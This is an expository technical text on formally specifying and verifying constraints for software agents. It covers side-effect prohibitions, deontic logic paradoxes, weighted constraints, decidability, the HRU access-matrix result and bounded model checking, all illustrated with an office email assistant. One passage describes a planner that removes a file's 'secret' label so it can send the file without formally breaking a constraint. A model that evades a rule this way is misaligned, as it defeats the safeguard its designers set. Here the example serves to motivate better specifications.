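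An assistant that declines every request also makes the reactive rule true. Logically, the two alternatives in the consequent are equally good. Kowalski and Sadri acknowledge that some alternatives are better in practice, but leave the choice to a separate control mechanism.

### Prohibitions on side effects

The disabled form is an instance of a problem that Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which a robot's duty not to harm people comes before its duty to obey them. In one of their scenarios, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni gave planning programs two kinds of constraint, `dont-disturb` and `restore`.

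A *plan* is a sequence of actions A1, ..., An. Let W0 be the description of the world before the plan starts and Wj the description after action j. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every way of replacing the variables in C with names and for every j from 1 to n:

if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wj

For the disk, C could be "f is on the backup tape or f is still a file". This is true of every document at the start, so it must remain true after every step. The constraint takes priority over orders, so if the agent can only free up space by deleting documents with no backup, it should refuse.

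The definition compares each state with the initial one, so it prohibits only new violations. In Weld and Etzioni's example, an agent must keep Gore's files unreadable to others, but it need not protect one that was already readable when the agent started. Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is therefore consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The drawback is that if `payroll` has already gone to Bob, a `dont-disturb` constraint against sending secret files to outsiders no longer stops the assistant from sending it to him again.

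The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. It compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out the condition under which the effect would violate the constraint. The command that deletes `paper.tex` makes "`paper.tex` is a file" false, so it violates the constraint above if `paper.tex` is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing, so the planner may add it.
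- **Confront:** if the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the action takes place.
- **Evade:** the planner arranges for the violating condition to be false, in this case by copying `paper.tex` to tape first.
- **Refuse:** the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The file exists at the start and the command deletes it unconditionally, so only evasion and refusal are available. The test takes little computation, and the amount needed for one action and one constraint grows with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

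Evasion works well for backups, but it can go wrong for the office assistant. Suppose the constraint is that F has not gone to R, or F is not secret, or R is not an outsider. Sending `payroll` to Bob violates it if `payroll` is secret and Bob is an outsider. The planner can evade the violation by making either condition false. If the assistant has a tool for changing labels, it may remove the label "secret" from `payroll` and then send the file, which satisfies the constraint at every step. The designers can prevent this by adding `dont-disturb(secret(F))`, and they need a similar constraint for `outside` if the assistant can edit the staff list. In general, a prohibition has to cover the facts it depends on as well as the action.

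The `restore` constraint is weaker and applies to objects such as drawers, which an agent may open as long as it closes them again. C needs to be true only at the end of the plan, and only if the user's goal does not require C to be false. The order of priority is therefore `dont-disturb`, then the user's goal, then `restore`. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. If it has to uncompress a file to print it, it adds a step to compress the file again. The planner does not reconsider how it reaches the goal once it starts cleaning up, so it can choose a messy plan and miss a clean one. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

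All of this assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes anything, and that every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni state these assumptions, along with a requirement that the description of each action list every atom it changes. Most of them fail in an office. If a colleague marks the report as secret after the assistant has planned to send it to Bob, a plan that was safe when the planner tested it will be unsafe by the time the assistant carries it out. Weld and Etzioni end by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

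### Duties that conflict or come too late

In the formulas so far, a constraint either holds or fails. Many policies also include duties that apply only after someone breaks another duty, such as a rule that the assistant must alert the security team if it leaks a file. Philosophers call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*, and they are surprisingly hard to formalise.

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard version adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O p means that p is obligatory. Roughly, O p is true if p is true in every world where everyone does what they should. In this version, if p and "if p then q" are both obligatory, then q is obligatory too, and p and not-p are never both obligatory.

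Roderick Chisholm found a set of four innocent sentences that cause trouble for this logic:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O go.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O (go → tell).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O ¬tell.
4. He does not go: ¬go.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply O tell, while 3 and 4 imply O ¬tell, so the set is inconsistent. Yet in English, the four sentences describe a man who has failed in his duty and should at least not mislead anyone. Rewriting sentence 2 or 3 does not help much, because the new version follows from the other sentences and adds nothing. If sentence 2 becomes go → O tell, it follows from ¬go. If sentence 3 becomes O (¬go → ¬tell), it follows from O go.

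Kowalski and Satoh drop the operator O and divide the content of the sentences in two. The *hard goals* are ordinary formulas that every acceptable model must satisfy. A separate ranking then determines which of the acceptable models are better, and the agent should bring about a best one. For Jones, the hard goals are go → tell and ¬go → ¬tell, and models in which he goes are better than models in which he doesn't. There are four candidate models:

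| True atoms | go → tell | ¬go → ¬tell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | true | acceptable |
| go | false | true | excluded |
| tell | true | false | excluded |
| go, tell | true | true | acceptable and best |

Kowalski and Satoh call p obligatory if it is true in all the best models, so Jones ought to go and ought to tell. Once it is clear that he is not going, `go` is no longer an atom he can make true. Only the model with no true atoms is left, so he ought not to tell. The ranking of the models does not change, and no contradiction arises.

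However, the definition now also implies that Jones ought not to go, because he doesn't go in the only remaining model. Kowalski and Satoh get a similar result in another example, which implies that a man ought to have been robbed, and they admit that this is unintuitive. They reply that an agent should use the specification to find a best model, rather than to derive a list of obligations. The same distinction resolves an old puzzle about a letter. If it is obligatory to mail the letter, it follows that it is obligatory to mail it or burn it, yet burning it does not fulfil the original duty. In a best model the agent mails the letter. But if someone gave only the derived obligation to another program as its task, that program could satisfy it by burning the letter, so designers should be careful about passing derived duties from one agent to another.

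A second version of the example turns each duty into a choice between fulfilling it and incurring a *sanction*, as in `go or sanction1`, and ranks models with fewer sanctions as better. When Jones stays at home, the best remaining model contains the atom `sanction1`, which records that he broke a duty.

Such alternatives matter when an agent has to carry on after a violation. James Forrester's *paradox of gentle murder* combines a duty not to kill with a duty to kill gently if one kills at all. In Kowalski and Satoh's version without sanctions, killing gently is a hard goal for anyone who kills. If someone then kills violently, no model satisfies the goals, so the specification doesn't determine what to do next. With sanctions, a best model still exists, in which the killer incurs both an ordinary and a severe penalty. The office assistant's constraint against leaking files has the same weakness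 as the version without sanctions. If Bob already has `payroll`, the constraint is false whatever the assistant does, and a planner that requires it will find no plan, not even one to alert the security team.

Duties can also conflict without anyone having broken one. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who felt bound both to join the resistance and to stay with his ageing mother. Standard deontic logic treats these duties as a contradiction. In Kowalski and Satoh's version, every acceptable model contains at least one sanction, and two models tie for best, one in which he joins and one in which he stays. He therefore ought to do one or the other, and he may choose which. Designers who don't want an agent to choose freely in such a case have to extend the ranking.

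### Degree, risk and trade-offs

Kowalski and Satoh's sanctions begin to address the yes-or-no character of hard constraints, under which a plan that leaks one file violates the constraint just as much as a plan that leaks a thousand. Weld and Etzioni encountered the same problem with resources when they asked how many eggs an agent should break to make an omelette. A `dont-disturb` constraint on eggs would forbid the omelette, while omitting the constraint would let the agent use every egg in the kitchen.

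Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose Alice is entitled to `payroll`, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone else is reading her mail. A hard constraint that forbids any chance of a leak would stop the assistant from emailing the file to anyone. A constraint that checks only whether Alice is an outsider does not account for the risk.

Answer set programming can express degrees with *weak constraints*. A solver may violate a weak constraint at a cost, and it looks for a stable model with the lowest total cost. Suppose that Alice has requested both files and Bob has requested the report. The planning program for the office assistant could then include:

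```
:~ request(F,R), not sent(F,R).  [1,F,R]
:~ sent(F,R), secret(F).         [2,F,R]
```

The first line adds a penalty of 1 for each request that the assistant does not fulfil. The second adds a penalty of 2 for each secret file it emails, even to an insider. Designers who consider a leak of `payroll` as bad as 100 unfulfilled requests could get the 2 by multiplying 100 by the 1 in 50 chance above. `F` and `R` appear in the brackets so that the solver counts each pair separately.

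Eight selections of emails satisfy the hard constraint. Sending all three permitted emails has a penalty of 2, because one contains `payroll`, and sending nothing has a penalty of 3. The best selection sends the report to Alice and Bob and withholds `payroll` from Alice, for a penalty of 1. If the chance that someone is reading Alice's mail were 1 in 200, the expected penalty for sending her the file would be 0.5, and the best plan would be to fulfil all three requests. The weights also solve the problem of the assistant that declines everything, since each request it declines now adds to the penalty.

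Weak constraints can also have priority levels, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level before it considers the next. If the designers put secrecy above service, the assistant would never email Alice the secret payroll file, however many requests that would satisfy and however small the risk. Levels suit cases where one concern really does take precedence over another. If a large enough gain should outweigh a loss, the designers can use weights instead.

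Weights share a problem with reward functions, because the solver will accept any violation that lowers the total penalty. But designers can use hard constraints to decide which matters are open to trade-offs. Before the solver compares penalties, the hard constraint removes every plan in which `payroll` goes to Bob.

Finding the best plan is usually harder than finding an acceptable one. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints over *utility functions*, which give every state of the world a value, partly because an agent may have to examine every plan to find the best one. Kowalski and Satoh treat the best model as an ideal that an agent with limited time can approximate. This is fairly safe because the goals are kept separate from the ranking. If the solver has to stop early, the assistant can use the best plan found so far, which still satisfies every hard constraint but may leave more requests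 unfulfilled than necessary.

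## What can be decided from a specification

A solver that stops early may still return a usable plan, but it has not shown that no acceptable plan leaks `payroll`. Showing that requires a definite answer. A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm stops whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when it is no. Whether a machine can answer questions about a specification, and how quickly, depends mostly on the specification's language. Machines can generally settle fewer questions about specifications written in more expressive languages.

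### Vocabularies without functions

Hinrichs and Genesereth prove that Herbrand logic without function symbols can express exactly what propositional logic can. Propositional logic has no objects or variables, only symbols that are true or false and connectives such as "and" and "not". To prove the result, they translate Herbrand logic into propositional logic. They first replace every formula that contains variables with its instances, so that "for all x" becomes a conjunction with one part for each name, and "there is an x" becomes a disjunction. They then replace each ground atom with its own propositional symbol.

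In the office assistant's vocabulary, the first step turns "something may receive `payroll`" into:

allowed(payroll,report) ∨ allowed(payroll,payroll) ∨ allowed(payroll,alice) ∨ allowed(payroll,bob)

The second step turns the 48 ground atoms into 48 symbols. The symbols have finitely many combinations of truth values, so a machine could test a conclusion against each one, and entailment is decidable. Hinrichs and Genesereth point out that their result concerns only what the two logics can express. A machine may still process the original formulas, which contain variables, more efficiently than their translation.

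### The grounding problem

The first step of the translation, called *grounding*, also applies to logic programs, and most answer set solvers begin with it. A rule with k variables has n^k instances over n names. The rules for `blocked` and `allowed` have two variables each, so with four names they have 16 instances each. The numbers grow quickly:

| Names | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables |
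|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Four variables are not unusual. A constraint that compares two emails needs a file and a recipient for each.

Grounders, the programs that ground rules, avoid much of this work. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) describes "intelligent grounding", which simplifies the instances without changing the program's stable models. The office assistant's facts list one secret file and one outsider, so only one of the 16 instances of `blocked` can apply. After all such simplifications, only the specification's ten true atoms remain.

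This works less well when the solver has choices to make. In the planning program, the facts don't determine which `sent` atoms are true, so the grounder has to keep the instances for every possible choice. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (Semmelrock and Friedrich, 2026) measures the effect on a simplified problem from Siemens, in which a solver places things in cabinets and cabinets in rooms. For any two things, one constraint forbids putting the lower-numbered thing in the higher-numbered cabinet. It has an instance for each combination of a pair of things and a pair of cabinets, which comes to about 252 million instances for 400 things and 80 cabinets.

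Solvers that ground the whole program first could handle at most 400 things within an hour. *Lazy grounding*, which creates instances only when the search needs them, reached about 2,100 with search heuristics written for this problem. Another system built the constraints into the solver instead of grounding them. Its ground programs stayed small, but the search took so long that it reached only 350 things. Real configurations can have 30,000 components and more complicated requirements. Semmelrock and Friedrich also made the test easy by supplying exactly the number of cabinets and rooms required.

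Another remedy is to ground the program over fewer names. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminution*, note that a planner for a household robot would usually fail even with a few hundred objects because grounding takes too long. Selecting a subset of names cut grounding time by up to 70% on average across their five benchmarks. But a solution for the selected names may not extend to the others. Suppose a solver has to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that neighbours always differ. If the selection leaves out a node with three neighbours, the solver may give those neighbours three different colours, leaving none for that node.

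Yang and colleagues call a selection *admissible* if every stable model of the smaller program is part of a stable model of the full one. A selection is trivially admissible if the smaller program has no stable models. Finding no plan for the selected names therefore doesn't show that the full program has none.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues survey the computational complexity of such questions in *Complexity and expressive power of logic programming* (2001). They distinguish *data complexity*, where the rules are fixed and the facts vary, from *program complexity*, where the facts are fixed and the rules vary.

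When the rules are fixed, Datalog takes polynomial time, because the number of variables k is constant and n^k is therefore a polynomial in the number of names. *Monadic Datalog over Finite Structures with Bounded Treewidth* (2008) notes that a machine can evaluate the resulting ground program in time proportional to its size. A company can therefore add staff and files under the same rules without evaluation time growing exponentially, although n^4 is already a lot of work for a large company.

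If the rules are also part of the input, Datalog is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses rules to simulate a computer that runs for exponentially many steps. A relation with 40 places and only the names `0` and `1` can number about a trillion steps in binary. A small set of rules defines which number follows which and how the computer's memory changes at each step.

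Even a single rule can be hard. Consider six facts of the form `differ(red,green)`, one for each ordered pair of different colours among red, green and blue, and this rule:

```
colourable :- differ(A,B), differ(B,C), differ(A,C), differ(C,D).
```

The rule fires if three colours are enough for a network with nodes A to D, where each `differ` links two neighbours. A similar rule for a network of 200 nodes has 200 variables. Deciding whether one such rule fires is *NP-complete*. For an NP-complete problem, a machine can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Dantsin and colleagues report that program complexity comes close to data complexity when the number of variables is limited. Designers should therefore limit the number of variables if users or the agent can add rules to a policy.

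Stratified negation and the well-founded semantics do not make Datalog harder in these terms, but the stable model semantics does. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a given atom follows. Under the stable model semantics, an atom follows if it is true in every stable model. Each problem is complete for its class.

| Language | Fixed rules, varying facts | Varying rules |
|---|---|---|
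| Datalog, also with stratified or well-founded negation | P | EXPTIME |
| Datalog with stable models | co-NP | co-NEXPTIME |
| Datalog with stable models and "or" in rule heads | Π₂ᵖ | co-NEXPTIME with an NP oracle |

Deciding whether a ground program has a stable model is NP-complete. A machine can check a candidate quickly by computing the reduct and its least model, but there may be exponentially many candidates. Deciding whether an atom is true in every stable model is co-NP-complete. A stable model without the atom is a counterexample, which a machine can also check quickly. A careful monitor has to answer this second question before it allows an action. Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case, but the solver may still run out of time. The monitor should then refuse the action, because otherwise the guarantee fails.

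Rules with "or" in the head are useful for incomplete knowledge, such as "every person is an insider or an outsider", but they can make it hard to check a candidate model. Once a head contains "or", the reduct may have many minimal models. To confirm a candidate, the machine has to rule out every smaller model of the reduct, so one search takes place inside another. Deciding whether a stable model exists is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) credits the lower bound to Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. The rule about insiders and outsiders does not make the problem this hard by itself. Dantsin and colleagues explain that "or" does not add this complexity if no two atoms in the same head depend on each other through loops of positive conditions. Ordinary rules that use `not` can then replace the "or".

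### One function symbol

Adding even one function, such as `manager`, to the vocabulary makes the list of names infinite, so complete grounding is impossible. For rules without negation, a machine can still derive any atom that follows, but it may run forever when checking an atom that does not follow.

Hinrichs and Genesereth show how bad this can get by writing arithmetic as formulas. The name `0` stands for zero and the function `s` adds one, so `s(s(0))` is 2. Slightly simplified, their rules for addition and multiplication are:

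```
add(0,Y,Y).
add(s(X),Y,s(Z)) :- add(X,Y,Z).
mult(0,Y,0).
mult(s(X),Y,W)   :- mult(X,Y,Z), add(Z,Y,W).
```

The last rule, for example, says that (x + 1) · y is x · y plus y. The rules can now express any polynomial equation over the natural numbers. Hinrichs and Genesereth describe the extension to negative integers as straightforward but tedious. Take the equation x² = 3y + 2. The claim that it has a solution is that some X, Y and Z satisfy:

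```
mult(X,X,s(s(Z))), mult(s(s(s(0))),Y,Z)
```

If there is a solution, the rules derive both atoms in finitely many steps. Since the rules contain no negation, the derived atoms are true in every model, so the claim follows. If there is no solution, the claim is false in the least model and does not follow. An algorithm that decided entailment would therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in integers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this, so entailment is undecidable. This kind of claim is still semi-decidable, because a machine can try all the numbers in turn and stop if it finds a solution.

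The second half of the proof concerns the opposite claim, that no numbers solve the equation. It needs two more axioms, that every sum is unique and that every product is unique, both of which Hinrichs and Genesereth include in their account of arithmetic. The claim then follows exactly when the equation has no solution. Without these axioms, a model could contain the false atom for 1 · 1 = 5 as well as the correct one, and x = 1, y = 1 would appear to solve the example.

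Suppose entailment were semi-decidable. One could then run two programs side by side, one searching for a solution to a polynomial equation and the other testing whether the absence of a solution is entailed. One of them would always stop, so together they would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution, which is impossible. Entailment in Herbrand logic with functions is therefore not even semi-decidable.

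The first half of the proof corresponds to existence claims about an agent, such as "Some outsider can receive a secret file," and the second to general claims, such as "No outsider can ever receive a secret file." If the vocabulary includes functions, a machine can often confirm a leak by finding one, but no algorithm can confirm the absence of a leak in every case where there is none. Individual cases may still be easy. For example, a short proof shows that x² = 3y + 2 has no integer solution, because a square never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

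Hinrichs and Genesereth also prove that no algorithm can confirm, for every consistent specification with functions, that it has a model. The problem is harder for stable models. In *Finite Groundings for ASP with Functions*, Gerlach, Carral and Hecher (2024) describe the basic questions as highly undecidable and report that current solvers produce no result even in simple cases. They identify classes of programs for which the existence of a stable model is at least semi-decidable.

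Designers who need functions can often avoid these problems by restricting how the functions are used. If names may contain at most five nested uses of `manager`, the office assistant's four names become 24 instead of infinitely many. Designers can also prohibit recursion. Dantsin and colleagues report that logic programming with functions but without recursion or negation is decidable, although it can take exponential time or worse.

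### Infinite sets and finite proofs

Functions also affect what a proof can look like. A logic is *compact* if every unsatisfiable set of sentences has a finite unsatisfiable subset. Hinrichs and Genesereth show that Herbrand logic is not compact with this infinite set:

p(a), p(f(a)), p(f(f(a))), ..., ∃x ¬p(x)

Suppose that `a` is the first day, `f` gives the next day, and `p` means that no leak occurs on that day. If the vocabulary contains only these symbols, every day appears in the list, so the last sentence contradicts the others taken together. But any finite subset omits at least one day, and a leak on that day alone makes every sentence in the subset true.

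The listed sentences entail that no leak ever occurs, but no finite proof can derive this from them. A finite proof uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those fail to rule out a leak on at least one day.

Genesereth and Kao reply that this causes no practical difficulty because people work with finite sets of premises. That is a fair answer to the example, but not to the argument about integer equations, which uses only a handful of axioms, and they call the lack of a complete proof procedure more disturbing. They are right that Tarskian proofs stay valid, because each Herbrand model corresponds to a Tarskian model whose objects are the names themselves. Anything true in all Tarskian models of a specification is therefore true in all its Herbrand models, so designers can rely on any proof that an existing theorem prover finds.

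Herbrand semantics also permits proofs by induction. Two sentences can replace the infinite list, one stating that no leak occurs on the first day and the other that if no leak occurs on one day, none occurs on the next. Induction then proves in a few lines that no leak ever occurs. This conclusion doesn't follow under Tarskian semantics, which allows unnamed days. But the result about integer equations applies to induction too, so some true safety claims have no proof. If a prover fails to prove that an agent is safe, designers can't conclude that it is unsafe.

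### What decidable languages leave out

The simplest way to guarantee an answer is to stay with Datalog and its finite vocabulary, but some ordinary policies are then hard or impossible to write. Suppose that nobody may receive more than five files. Without a way to count, a constraint has to mention six different files:

```
:- sent(F1,R), sent(F2,R), sent(F3,R), sent(F4,R), sent(F5,R),
   sent(F6,R), F1<F2, F2<F3, F3<F4, F4<F5, F5<F6.
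```

With 100 files, this has about 1.2 billion instances for each recipient. Answer set programming therefore provides *aggregates*, which compute a number from a set. Semmelrock and Friedrich use one to limit each cabinet to five things, and the same construction works here with one instance for each recipient:

```
:- person(R), 6 <= #count { F : sent(F,R) }.
```

A rule that more than half the board must approve a release is harder to express, because the number of approvals required depends on the size of the board. Dantsin and colleagues show that Datalog programs, even with stratified or well-founded negation, cannot determine whether the number of objects is even. Every property that these languages can define is either almost always true or almost always false in large random databases. Evenness changes with each new object, and a majority exists in about half of all random votes,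 so these languages can define neither property.

The difficulty comes from the lack of any order among the objects. If the facts list the board members one after another, three rules are enough to test for an even number:

```
odd(X)  :- first(X).
even(Y) :- odd(X), next(X,Y).
odd(Y)  :- even(X), next(X,Y).
```

If the members are listed in order, their number is even if `even` is true of the last one. With such a list, stratified Datalog can express every question that a machine can answer in polynomial time.

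An order does not let Datalog build data structures of unlimited size. Datalog can follow a chain of forwarded emails of any length, provided every email already has a name. It cannot construct a name for an archive of two files, or for a second archive that contains the first. Some rule languages let a rule assert that an unnamed object exists, as in "every file has an owner". *The Impact of Disjunction on Reasoning under Existential Rules* (Morak, 2014) reports that answering questions with such rules is undecidable in general, but that several restrictions on their form make it decidable.

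When a company revises a policy written in plain Datalog, a machine can always compute what the old and new rules permit for today's staff and files. The harder question is whether the new rules could permit something the old ones would not under any possible set of facts. Dantsin and colleagues report that this is undecidable for Datalog in general, but decidable if at least one of the two versions avoids recursion.

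## Verifying an agent before it runs

To *verify* an agent, a machine must show that no state the agent could reach violates a constraint. Evaluating the agent's rules, such as computing what a policy permits for today's staff and files, covers only one state.

Suppose members of the payroll team may add colleagues to the team and edit the list of outsiders, and the office assistant carries out both kinds of request. The rules currently block `payroll` for Bob. But a payroll clerk could add Alice to the team, and Alice could then take Bob off the list. After these two permitted changes, the assistant may email him the salaries. Evaluating the rules on the current state would not reveal this.

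If an agent has finitely many states, a program can check the constraint in every state the agent can reach. The program starts with the initial state, adds every state that one action can lead to, and repeats this from the new states until it finds no more. This is the simplest form of *model checking*. However, people create files and companies hire staff, and each new object can add new states, so the list may never be complete.

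### Whether a permission can ever leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem for the permissions on a shared computer. Their model is a table called an *access matrix*, with a row for each *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object. Each entry lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too.

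A *command* tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. The operations can enter or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. One typical command lets the owner of a file share it:

```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that lacked it immediately before. Any system that lets people share files leaks rights in this sense. To check whether Bob can safely be given a right, we therefore remove from the matrix everyone trusted not to pass it on, then check whether the right can still leak. It is easy to check whether a given command leaks the right from a given matrix, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether some sequence of commands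 leads to a leak.

Their proof uses commands to imitate a *Turing machine*, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Its current state and the symbol under the head determine its next move. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject. The subject has a right to itself named after the cell's symbol, and it owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. The subject under the head has another right to itself, named after the machine's state. If the tape holds W, X, Y and Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the matrix is:

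| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that in state q the machine replaces X with Y, moves left and enters state p. The corresponding command checks that `s1` owns `s2` and that `s2` has the rights X and q to itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives `s2` the right Y to itself and gives `s1` the right p to itself. If the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject and transfers the right `end` to it. At most one command applies at any time, so the commands simulate the machine exactly. The right named after the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does.

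A designer can still prove that a particular system is safe. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give an example in which Alice owns a file and nobody starts with the right `read`. The only command that grants `read` requires the person granting it to have it already, so nobody ever gets it. The property that nobody has `read` is an *invariant*, meaning that it is true at the start and every action preserves it. But a system in which nobody can ever read a file has little use, like an assistant that never sends anything.

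The general problem becomes decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because the matrix then has finitely many possible contents. Harrison and colleagues show that this restricted problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Known algorithms for it can take exponential time. Forbidding deletion instead leaves the problem undecidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specific system in 1976 whose security a machine can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

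The problem is also decidable, though NP-complete, if each command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic", since a single command could not create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the proof, which several textbooks had repeated, and gave a corrected proof of the same result. The original proof assumed that the search for a leak can ignore deletions. But if everyone already has `read` to everything, no command can leak `read` until another command deletes it somewhere.

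Tripunitara and Li also question the 1976 definition of a leak. Under that definition, if Bob loses `read` and then gets it back, this counts as a leak. They think the intended question was most likely whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, and they show that this version is also undecidable.

### Whether two policies permit the same things

Whether a revised Datalog policy could permit something new is undecidable too. Shmueli (1993), in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, proved this, and the same for whether two policies permit exactly the same things, by turning grammars into rules. To see how, suppose that a log records reviews, and that `step(X,L,Y)` means that a step labelled L leads from point X to point Y. A policy accepts part of the log if it consists of some number of openings followed by the same number of closings:

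```
ok(X,Z) :- step(X,open,Y), step(Y,close,Z).
ok(X,Z) :- step(X,open,V), ok(V,W), step(W,close,Z).
```

The rules work like a grammar. The shortest acceptable string is `open close`, and adding `open` at the front and `close` at the end of any acceptable string gives another. Shmueli translates context-free grammars, which can describe nesting like this, into Datalog. His own construction uses variables for the labels because his programs contain no names. The translated program accepts a chain of steps exactly when the grammar generates its labels. Checking whether two such programs agree on every log therefore means checking whether their grammars generate the same strings, which is known to be undecidable. It is even undecidable whether removing one condition from one rule changes what a program derives.

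Whether two policies differ is still semi-decidable, because a tool can try longer and longer logs until it finds one on which they differ. Given enough time, it can therefore find any mistake in a revision, but no tool can confirm every correct revision.

### Searching small models

Many verification tools search only up to a fixed size. In Alloy, a specification language and tool from Daniel Jackson's group at MIT, the user sets a *scope*, such as at most five files and five people. The tool translates the specification into propositional logic and uses a solver to look for a counterexample within that scope. This covers far more cases than ordinary testing. With five files and five people, the relation `sent` alone has 2^25 (about 34 million) possible values.

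Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there is", has a finite model. Trying one size after another will find a finite model if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none. Showing that a safety property has no finite counterexample requires that confirmation. The theorem also limits policy comparison, because rules that use `not` freely can express first-order conditions without recursion, so avoiding recursion no longer makes their equivalence decidable.

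A search through finite models can also miss models that exist only at infinite size. Consider three requirements for a log:

- Every entry has a later one: ∀x ∃y before(x,y)
- The order is transitive: ∀x ∀y ∀z (before(x,y) ∧ before(y,z) → before(x,z))
- No entry comes before itself: ∀x ¬before(x,x)

The natural numbers in their usual order satisfy all three requirements, but no finite, non-empty log does. Every entry would need a later one, so moving from entry to later entry in a finite log would eventually lead back to an entry already visited. By transitivity, that entry would come before itself, which the third requirement forbids.

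If the company adds these requirements to the office assistant's specification, the specification will have no finite model. A finite search will then find no counterexample to any claim, just as a program without stable models entails every formula. Designers should therefore first use the tool to look for an example that satisfies the specification. If it finds none, its failure to find a counterexample is not evidence that a claim holds.

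When examples do exist, "no counterexample up to size n" means that no model of size n or less violates the property. If the tool also limits the number of steps, the result covers only runs up to that length. Extending it to larger cases requires another argument. Jackson's *small-scope hypothesis* is that most errors show up in small examples. Alexandr Andoni and colleagues at MIT tested this in the early 2000s by planting errors in code for data structures, and exhaustive tests on small inputs caught most of them. That is evidence about lists and trees, but it does not show that access policies behave the same way. For example, if nobody may receive more than five files but the designers forgot to enforce this, a search with a scope of five files cannot find the violation, because it takes at least six files to break the rule.

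Sometimes a theorem determines how large the search has to be. Shmueli considers whether a Datalog program can derive any answer to a given question from some set of facts. It is enough to check one database, which has a single object and in which every stored relation is true of that object. If the program can derive an answer from any database, it can derive one from this database, because Shmueli's programs contain no negation and no names, so all the variables in a derivation can stand for the same object.

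The office assistant's rules have a similar bound. Its four stored relations, `file`, `person`, `secret` and `outside`, each apply to a single object, so there are only 2^4 = 16 kinds of object, depending on which relations hold for an object. Rules over these relations can't distinguish two objects of the same kind unless they mention names, compare objects or count them. If the rules do none of these things and a revised version permits an email that the old one forbids in some company, however large, then it also does so in a company with at most 16 objects. If a search of every company up to that size finds no such email, then no larger company has one either.

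### Unlimited objects, limited memory

An agent that runs for years may encounter any number of files and people and change the relations between them. In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) show that verification is still decidable if each state's relations involve only a limited number of objects. They use the *situation calculus*, a logic that identifies each situation by the sequence of actions leading to it. They assume unique names but not domain closure. A specification is *bounded* if there is a number b such that, in every reachable situation, each relation is true of fewer than b objects or combinations of objects.

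Their example is a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage locations. A robot moves items around, and new items can arrive forever. But each location holds at most one item, so the warehouse never contains more than k + 1 items at a time.

The bound suffices because the rules refer to items only through their relations. Suppose the items in two situations can be paired one to one so that the same relations hold among the paired items. Then the same kinds of action are possible in both situations, and the items in the resulting situations can be paired in the same way, so a checker can treat the two situations as one. With three storage locations and the dock, the only difference that matters is which of the four are occupied, which gives 2^4 = 16 patterns.

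Some properties concern a particular item over several steps, so the checker also needs a name for each item while it is in the warehouse. Once an item has left, the checker can reuse its name for a new arrival, and a finite supply of names is enough. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the resulting finite system satisfies the same formulas of their logic as the infinite one. The verification problem is EXPTIME-complete.

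One can verify several properties this way. The robot can always eventually empty the warehouse. If there is an item at the dock, the robot can always clear the dock in one step. It can't always clear a storage location in one step, because every location may be full, but it can always do so in two. However, the logic cannot express that an item that has left can later come back. Once the item is gone, it no longer appears in any relation, and the checker may have reused its name for another item.

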